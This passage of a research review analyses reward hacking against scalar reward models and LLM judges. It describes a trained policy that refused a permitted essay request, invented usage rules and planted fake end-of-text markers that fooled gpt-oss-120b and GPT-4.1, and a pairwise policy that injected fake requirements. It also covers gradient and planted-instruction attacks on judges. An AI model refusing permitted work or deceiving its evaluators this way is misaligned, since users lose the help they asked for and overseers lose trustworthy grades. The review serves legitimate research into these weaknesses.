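Training against judges that reason looked successful by the gold grades. Liu and colleagues then read what the Llama policy wrote after training against the distilled 4B judge. In one example, a user asks for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy refuses and says that platform rules forbid the request. It adds a marker that seems to end the response, followed by a comment that the refusal was correct. It then makes up rules that ban exactly what the user asked for, down to the word count, and repeats many times that the refusal was right.

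The policy used this strategy in all 100 inspected outputs, so it had become useless to anyone who wanted an answer. If those outputs were a random sample, we can be 95% confident that at least 97% of the policy's outputs used it.

gpt-oss-120b gave the refusal a 9. Its reasoning cited the invented rules as if they were real, concluded that the refusal was appropriate, and noted that the response contained no adversarial content. The prompt had told it to look for such content and to treat any response that contained it as very poor. The prompt also marked where the response began and ended, so the judge had the information to see that the "rules" were part of the response. Liu and colleagues then changed the prompt's format and structure and added warnings about this specific trick, including in the system prompt, which the model is supposed to give priority. The judge still failed to detect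 it.

The policy's method combines several things that a judge might reasonably reward in other cases. Refusing is right when a request breaks a real rule, and a judge often can't tell which rules a chatbot operates under, so the policy invents one. The need to combine several parts may also explain the long slow phase in training, since the strategy only works once they are in place and the policy had to find them by sampling. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest that the policies needed enough exploration to find an effective strategy, but they don't trace how it developed.

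Distillation probably explains why a trick learned against a 4B judge also worked on a model about 30 times larger. As with ensembles of reward models, we can split the training judge's grade into real quality, an error c that it shares with the gold judge, and an error u of its own. A policy earns the same reward for exploiting either error. If a worthless response gets a 9 because of u, the gold judge will give it a low grade, but if the 9 comes from c, the gold judge will give it a 9 too. By imitating the gold judge's reasoning, the distilled judges lost some of their own errors and probably picked up some of gpt-oss-120b's.

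Liu and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion, that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for a judge's effectiveness. The results without distillation support this, since those judges also reasoned before grading and their policies still failed with the gold judge. But effectiveness here means high grades from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and at least one policy earned those by deceiving it. On this evidence, a reasoning judge can still lead to reward hacking, in a form that the gold judge can't detect.

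Shared training can't fully explain the trick's success, because it also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. Liu and colleagues entered the Llama policy in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. On the 250 creative writing prompts, the policy scored 89.6%, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and behind only OpenAI's o3 among the established models. On the 500 harder prompts, which are mostly about programming and mathematics, it scored 39.1%, which is still high for an 8B model, since Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 9.2%.

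The two Qwen policies did worse on this benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models. A developer therefore can't assume that every policy will find an attack this general, but one such attack was enough to put a chatbot that refuses to write essays near the top of a writing benchmark.

### Pairwise comparison against a trained attacker

Raina and colleagues recommended pairwise comparison as an effective defence, despite its cost. Liu and colleagues' results show that how well it works depends heavily on the attacker. GPT-4.1 preferred the refusals in pairwise comparisons, even though the policy had trained against an absolute judge.

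They also trained a Llama policy directly against a pairwise judge, a distilled Qwen3-8B model that reasons before choosing. The reward for each response is the share of the other responses in its GRPO group that it beats. This takes many more judgements, because a group of eight needs only 8 grades but contains 28 pairs. Training took about six times as long as with an absolute judge. The resulting policy did even better on Arena-Hard-V2:

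| Model | Creative writing | Harder prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama policy, absolute reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |

These scores include the benchmark's correction for style. Without it, the pairwise policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, well above every other model.

This policy attacked the judge's comparison of the two answers. Its outputs contained many fake end-of-text markers and repeated praise for its own answer. They also restated the user's request with extra requirements, which the policy's answer met and the competing answer, written for the real request, usually did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and marked the competing answer down for missing them. On the harder prompts, the benchmark requires the judge to write its own answer before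 comparing the two, but this didn't prevent the deception.

Raina and colleagues' explanation for the strength of pairwise comparison still makes sense for the attack they studied, because four fixed words can't be tailored to the question or the other answer. But a trained policy can write a new attack for every prompt. It doesn't need to see the competing answer, because almost any answer will fail to meet a sufficiently specific invented requirement.

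A pairwise judge that doesn't reason was no safer in training. Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of ordinary pairs, compared with 94.8% for their reasoning judge, and the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking.

### Results that rest on a model as the gold judge

Many experiments on reward hacking use a strong model as the gold judge because human ratings are slow and expensive. The experiments of Liu and colleagues show that this test can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. Something has gone wrong if the gold grade falls while the training grade rises, but if both rise, the policy may have improved or may have found an error that both judges make.

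How much this weakens an earlier result depends on how that result used the gold judge. Bukharin and colleagues counted a simulated attack as a success only when the gold model disagreed with the target, so an error shared by both models would have made the attacks look weaker than they were. Shared errors are a bigger problem for their finding that retraining keeps a policy's quality from falling, because that finding treats a high gold score as evidence of quality. The problem may be small, since their reward models learned only from the gold model's preferences. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with judges that had learned from grades alone did not learn tricks that fooled the gold judge.

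Using a final judge that had no part in training is a sensible precaution, but such a judge can still be fooled. Tamber and colleagues took this precaution when they had Gemini 3 Flash compare their policies, but GPT-4.1 also had no part in training, and it failed. Liu and colleagues recommend against relying on a single judge or benchmark, and suggest using several judges and prompts, updating the rubrics and training judges on adversarial examples. They did not test whether any of these measures would have caught their policies. Several judges would help only if at least one recognised the trick, and both of the large models in their study missed it.

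Reading a sample of the outputs takes much less work. If 5% of a policy's outputs used a trick like the invented rules, a random sample of 100 would include at least one such output 99.4% of the time. A person would recognise this trick at once, although subtler ones, such as a plausible error in a long proof, could fool a human reader too.

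## Whether scalar models are easier to exploit than generative judges

Scalar reward models and generative judges have both failed badly under attack, but on different tasks and against different attackers. To tell whether the form of the output matters, we can start with what an attacker can compute in each case.

### A one-word verdict is also a linear score

Suppose a judge must reply "yes" or "no" to the question of whether a response is good, without reasoning first. Its output layer has a vector u_v for every token v in the vocabulary. The dot product u_v·h, called the token's logit, determines how likely that token is. If we consider only the two possible verdicts,

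P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = e^(u_yes·h) / (e^(u_yes·h) + e^(u_no·h)) = σ((u_yes − u_no)·h)

The expression inside σ is the reward head's formula, with w = u_yes − u_no and b = 0. Its gradient at position i is J_iᵀ(u_yes − u_no), so anyone with white-box access can run HotFlip or GCG on this judge, as they can on a scalar reward model.

The same is true of a judge that gives a grade, if the developer averages the possible grades by their probabilities. With p_k for the probability of grade k and s for the average, the derivative of s with respect to h is

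Σ_k p_k (k − s) u_k

For a judge that is 60% likely to give a 3 and 40% likely to give a 4, the derivative is 0.24(u_4 − u_3). Unlike w, this direction depends on which grades are likely, and the derivative shrinks to zero as the probability of one grade approaches 1. An attacker can avoid this by maximising the gap between the logits of a high grade and a low one.

A developer fits w to preference data, while u_yes and u_no start out as parts of a general language model. This difference could change which strings score too high, but it doesn't make those strings any harder to find.

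### What written reasoning does to the gradient

If the judge writes out reasoning before its verdict, the calculation changes. The judge samples each token of its reasoning, and a sampled token doesn't vary smoothly with the embeddings of the response, so a backward pass from the verdict stops there. Let z be the reasoning, p(z) its probability given the prompt and response, and f(z) the grade that follows from it. The expected grade is the sum of p(z)f(z) over every possible z, and its gradient is

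average over sampled z of [∇f(z) + f(z) · ∇log p(z)]

The ∇f(z) term measures the response's direct effect on the grade with the reasoning held fixed. The other term measures the response's effect on what the judge writes, and has the same form as the policy-gradient update in reinforcement learning. An attacker with the weights can compute both terms for any z, but has to average over many samples to get a usable estimate, and each sample takes hundreds of tokens to generate.

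Comparing candidates directly also takes many more judgements. Suppose an edit raises the chance of a favourable verdict from 50% to 55%. An attacker who sees only verdicts needs about 800 for each version before the difference reaches two standard errors. The token-swap experiments allowed up to 131,072 candidates, and testing that many this way would take more than 100 million judgements. If the judge doesn't reason and the attacker can see its probabilities, one reading per candidate is enough.

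The attacker can avoid the sampling by writing a piece of favourable reasoning and searching for a response that makes the judge likely to produce it. The log-probability of a fixed text is differentiable, and GCG used the same idea to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. The attack may not always work, because the judge may still produce other reasoning when given the response.

A judge's reasoning is less of an obstacle to attacks that don't need gradients. Adv-RM, TOMPA and ordinary policies all learn from scores, and reasoning only makes those scores noisier. That noise can still offer some protection. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes a controlled experiment in which a checker accepted any response that contained a certain word. The trained policy ended with 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When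 the loophole worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. A judge whose reasoning varies may make some tricks unreliable in the same way, but the policy that invented usage rules found a trick that kept working.

### Bounded grades, rival responses and hidden instructions

A judge that grades from 0 to 9 limits how much an attack can gain. If a good answer gets an 8, no other response can beat it by more than one point. A scalar model has no such limit, and TOMPA's best gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by a wider margin than those answers outscored random tokens. A ceiling on grades therefore gives a KL penalty a better chance of outweighing the reward for a strange string.

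A bad response can still get the top score under the ceiling. The policy that learned to submit only a short heading was trained against a judge that could only output yes or no. Developers can also cap a scalar model's score, as Yuan and colleagues did, so this advantage isn't exclusive to judges.

A scalar model scores each response in a separate pass, so nothing in one response can lower the score of another. A pairwise judge reads both responses at once, and the policy with the invented requirements exploited this to make the competing response look worse.

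*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) argues that pairwise rewards reduce reward hacking, because absolute scores are poorly calibrated across prompts, while win probabilities give more weight to close comparisons. A preliminary experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found the opposite. Its judge saw two solutions and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred, and the policy hacked this reward faster than a reward based on single solutions. The comparison trained the policy more efficiently towards whatever the judge preferred, which wasn't always the correct solution.

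Text in a response can also change a generative judge's task. During training in *ScalePRM* (2025), the policy learned to add another problem to its response, and the generative reward model graded that problem instead of the real one. The reward model gave perfect scores while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. A scalar model has no written task to replace, but its backbone is usually a chatbot trained to follow instructions, so planted text may still affect its score.

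### The argument for written reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue for generative judges in *R-Align*. They say a scalar model compresses many different human judgements into one number and leaves the reasons implicit, so it can rely too heavily on length or formatting without anyone noticing. A generative judge has to write its reasons, which the developer can check.

They measured the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose explanations missed the real reason. In one example, a user describes a presentation that went terribly, and the judge correctly picks the kinder reply but says it did so because the reply has bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro decided whether each explanation matched a reference.

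They then compared two judges with almost the same accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B picked the right response 74.7% of the time, but 59.0% of those correct verdicts had unsound explanations. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 74.1% and 40.0%. When each judge supplied the reward for a Qwen3-8B policy, the reward rose in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, a difference that the judges' accuracy alone would not have predicted.

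The paper's remedy, also called R-Align, rewards a judge in training only when both its verdict and its explanation are right. Ordinary training on verdicts alone raised Qwen3-14B's share of unsound explanations on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2%. A policy trained with the R-Align judge averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, against 59.4 with the verdict-only judge and 53.9 before training.

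This is good evidence that checking explanations improves a generative judge, but much weaker evidence that generative judges are safer than scalar models, because the experiments include no scalar model and no optimised attack. The unsound explanations also show that a judge's stated reason can differ from what its verdict depends on, so its reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal the shortcut.

This measurement may be biased because Gemini 3 Pro also prepared the reference explanations. Its own explanations had the lowest failure rate in the comparison, 5.6% on HelpSteer3. Lai and colleagues checked its decisions against human annotators, but it may still favour explanations that resemble its own. During training, the researchers used gpt-oss-120b for the same task. That model accepted an invented usage policy in the study of reasoning judges.

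### The argument from trivial inputs

Zhao and colleagues got empty responses past many generative judges, and later work has found worse cases. Gupta and Joshi report an attack that picks tokens from a judge's own output distribution and pushed the rate of wrongly accepted responses above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They call this an upper bound, because with tokens that a policy might realistically add, the rate reached 27.5% to 58% on Llama-based judges and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

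Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict with xVerify, which they class as discriminative and which gives its verdict immediately. Each verifier decided whether a mathematics response matched a reference answer. When given simple patterns such as empty characters and garbled text, the verifiers that reasoned were easy to fool, with rates of up to 77.9% according to Gupta and Joshi, while xVerify was notably more robust.

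The difference persisted in training. Huang and colleagues further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as a verifier. This raised its average recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. But the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to exploit the trained verifier. The policy's best average across six mathematics benchmarks was 55.6, compared with 57.3 when it used the less accurate original verifier. In a separate run with a discriminative verifier, they saw no reward hacking.

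xVerify is a language model that outputs its verdict as text, so this result doesn't show that scalar models are safer. But by the derivation above, its verdict has the same mathematical form as a thresholded reward head's, so the result suggests that a direct verdict can be safer than a reasoned one. The verifiers also differed in size and training data, and either difference could explain the gap.

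Liu and colleagues found almost the reverse with open-ended writing, where the gold judge's grades collapsed for policies trained against non-reasoning judges. The difference in task may explain the disagreement. Checking a short answer against a reference takes little reasoning, so a long explanation mostly gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake, whereas judging an essay may require reasoning.

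### The same inputs on both kinds of model

reWordBench is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Wu and colleagues applied 28 changes to the preference pairs in RewardBench and measured how often each reward model still preferred the better response. They tested seven scalar models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and three generative judges, one with 8 billion and two with 70 billion. They read each judge's preference from the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", without written reasoning, so the test compares reward heads with verdict tokens.

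The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for six of the changes. The averages weight every model equally. The last two columns show a scalar model and a judge, both developed by Skywork and based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Change | Seven scalar models | Three judges | Skywork scalar, 8B | Skywork judge, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments call correct code bad and wrong code good | 61 | 56 | 71 | 76 |
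| The other response's code added where it never runs | 55 | 34 | 78 | 35 |
| Prompt written in a simple letter cipher | 27 | 12 | 25 | 14 |
| Good response pasted before the prompt, with an order to ignore it | 20 | 11 | 9 | 13 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 10 | 12 | 23 | 15 |
| Role-play jailbreak added to a harmful request | 15 | 27 | 1 | −4 |

The judges lost less accuracy on four of the six changes, but two of the three judges were far larger than any of the scalar models. The Skywork pair is a fairer comparison, and neither model was consistently better. The judge did much better than the scalar model with the extra code and slightly worse with the false comments.

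Models of the same kind often differed more from each other than the two kinds did. Under the role-play jailbreak, one 70B judge fell from 91% to 8%, almost always preferring the harmful answer, while the other lost only 3 points. Among the scalar models, the 20B one fell from 87% to 32% and several barely changed. Wu and colleagues also conclude that both kinds are brittle.

The false comments also show that planted text can mislead a scalar model. On average, the scalar models chose the correct code only 27% of the time when comments labelled it as bad, compared with 42% for the judges. A scalar model can give too much weight to a claim in the text, even though it can't obey an instruction as a judge might.

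These results don't show how the models compare under optimised attacks. People designed the changes by hand without tuning them to any model, and Wu and colleagues expect targeted attacks to do more damage. Taking the judges' verdicts from a single token also excludes the main feature that their advocates value.

### How much of the problem is in the reward head

Scalar models have a weakness that is easy to isolate because the whole score passes through one vector. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) used this property to repair eight open scalar models without retraining them.

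They first built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs. Each contains a good response and a "hacked" one with a specific flaw, such as false authority, a missing step in the argument or a caveat removed to please the user. Two lawyers drafted or revised the questions and good responses for 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5 mini added the flaws while keeping the length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

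On the 967 pairs set aside for testing, the eight models preferred the good response between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Nobody had tuned the flawed responses to these models, so a policy could find these errors by chance. Accuracy was much lower in some categories. When the flaw was a missing caveat, a 3B model based on Llama 3.2 chose the good response only 21.4% of the time. Larger models weren't always more accurate, since another 3B model scored 82.8% overall and a 20B model scored 79.9%.

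To repair a model, Liu, Bo and colleagues picked the three or four categories of legal and policy flaws on which it did worst. In each category they took the training pairs that fooled the model and averaged the difference between the hidden states of the hacked and good responses. This gives a direction v along which hacked responses tend to lie. They then reduced the part of w that points in these directions:

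w_new = w − αPw

P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the space spanned by the directions, and α sets the strength of the edit.

For example, suppose w is (3, 4) and there is one hacking direction, (1, 0). A good response with h = (1, 2) scores 3 + 8 = 11, and a hacked one with h = (3, 1.5) scores 9 + 6 = 15. With α = 1, w becomes (0, 4), the scores become 8 and 6, and the good response correctly ranks first.

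The chosen values of α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. A value of 1 removes the model's preference for these features, and higher values turn it into a penalty. At 2.5, the penalty is one and a half times as strong as the original preference.

In the paper's main results table, the eight models originally preferred the good response 62.3% of the time on average in the categories chosen for repair. Fine-tuning on a mix of ordinary and benchmark pairs raised this to 69.6%, and editing the head raised it to 86.2%. (According to the text, the average gain from the edit was 21.1 points, but the table implies 24.) In the other categories, the average rose by about one point. Five models improved slightly and three got slightly worse, although according to the text all eight improved.

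So for this kind of flaw, much of the problem is in how the reward head uses the hidden state. The backbone already represents hacked and good responses differently, and the original head rewards the difference. A developer with the weights can look for shortcuts in the hidden states, which weakens the argument that they are hard to see because the model outputs only a single score. The shortcuts weren't only about style. Removing just the direction associated with longer, more polished text lowered performance on the repaired categories by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full hacking directions raised it by 16.7.

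Liu, Bo and colleagues did not test the repair against gradient attacks or in policy training. An attacker with the edited weights can recompute the gradient from w_new and search again. The edit also can't help with a string whose hidden state looks like that of a good answer. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose α partly by its effect on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors, so the improvement they report there isn't fully independent evidence.

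The paper says the method doesn't directly apply to generative pairwise evaluators. For a judge that answers with one token, the obvious counterpart would be to edit u_yes − u_no. For a judge that writes out its reasoning, this edit wouldn't change the reasoning, where most of the error might be.

Another way to repair a scalar model is to change its training. Wu and colleagues penalised their model for giving different scores to a response and its paraphrase. On the harder chat questions, the penalty cut the average accuracy loss on reWordBench from 16.6 points to 8.7, though accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. The penalty also helped against changes that look nothing like a paraphrase.

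### The reported attacks side by side

The table lists attacks described earlier. The first six target scalar or process reward models, and the last three target generative judges.

| Attack | Access | Budget | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip swaps, Tamber and colleagues | White-box | Up to 131,072 candidates | Rejected response outscores the chosen one | 95.3% |
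| Masked-model swaps, Tamber and colleagues | Scores | Up to 131,072 candidates | The same | 99.3% |
| Added sequence, Tiwari and colleagues | White-box | 1,000 iterations, 100 tokens | Average score of eight wrong solutions rises | 0.305 to 0.924 |
| Search from scratch, Kwa and colleagues | White-box | 1,000 iterations, 133 tokens | Score rises above the chatbot's average | −0.33 to 2.24 |
| Adv-RM on an 8B model, Bukharin and colleagues | Scores of two models | 192 GPU-hours | High target score and very low gold score | 100% |
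| Gibberish by random permutation, Zhang and colleagues | Scores | About 1,500 training steps | Outscores GPT-5's answer | 100% |
| Four-word phrase, Raina and colleagues | Output probabilities | Word-by-word search on 40 summaries | Average grade out of 5 rises | 3.73 to 4.74 |
| Empty answers to Llama-3-70B, Zhao and colleagues | None | Ten fixed responses | Judge accepts the answer | 80.6% |
| Invented usage policy, Liu and colleagues | Grades from a 4B judge | 7,680 GPU-hours | GPT-4.1 prefers it to a baseline's response | 89.6% |

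The percentages in these rows measure different things, so ranking them doesn't show that scalar models are weaker. The 99.3% may include edits that actually improved a response. The 80.6% comes from empty answers that took no effort to find, given to a judge that could see the right answer. Many attackers would find the empty answers more useful than the edits, because they work without any access to the judge.

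The attack budgets aren't comparable either. Nobody has run a search of 131,072 candidates against the Llama judge, or used thousands of GPU-hours to train a policy against the reward model that the token swaps fooled. The targets range from a pre-2025 3B language model to GPT-4.1. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work, so this collection is weak evidence of how often attacks fail.

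### What a matched test would look like

A fair test would train three models from the same backbone on the same preference pairs, differing only in their output: one with a reward head, one that answers with a single verdict token, and one that reasons before giving its verdict. Existing studies supply parts of this design. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) ran reWordBench on Bradley-Terry and pairwise models built on the same backbone, but its purpose was to compare training methods. Liu and colleagues' comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning judges comes closer, but it had no model with a reward head and relied on a language model as the final authority.

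All three versions should grade one response at a time, so that the test doesn't confuse the effect of the output form with the effect of seeing a rival response. The verdict-token version can use the same Bradley-Terry loss as the scalar one, with (u_yes − u_no)·h as the score. The two would then differ mainly in the starting value of one vector, so we expect them to be about equally easy to attack. The reasoning version needs reinforcement learning, with a reward for grading the chosen response above the rejected one.

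The comparison has to equalize compute between the scalar model and the judge, and also between their attackers. If the prompt and response take up 500 tokens and the judge writes another 1,000, it processes about three times as many tokens as the scalar model. A developer could use the same compute to run three scalar models or one that is three times as large, so the test should include those options as well. With a fixed amount of compute, attackers get fewer tries against the reasoning judge, which is a real advantage for the defender. That advantage would be smaller if attackers were limited by queries instead of compute, so the results should cover both kinds of limit.

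Each version needs attacks designed for it. Attacks on the reward head and the verdict token would include gradient searches and masked-model swaps. Attacks on the reasoning judge would include planted instructions and searches for a response that triggers favourable reasoning. Training a policy on the scores would serve as an attack on all three. The fair figure for each version is the success rate of its most effective attack at a given budget, because a single attack could miss a serious weakness, as the gradient search on the Qwen process reward model did.

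Human raters would supply the gold judgements by comparing each attacked response with an ordinary one, without knowing which was which or which model the attack had targeted. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes about 390 attacked responses per version, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The main result would therefore need fewer than 1,200 comparisons, or about 3,500 judgements if three people rated each one. Repeating the training with several random seeds would cost more, but it is necessary because the Adv-RM experiments showed how much a reward model's weaknesses can depend on the seed.
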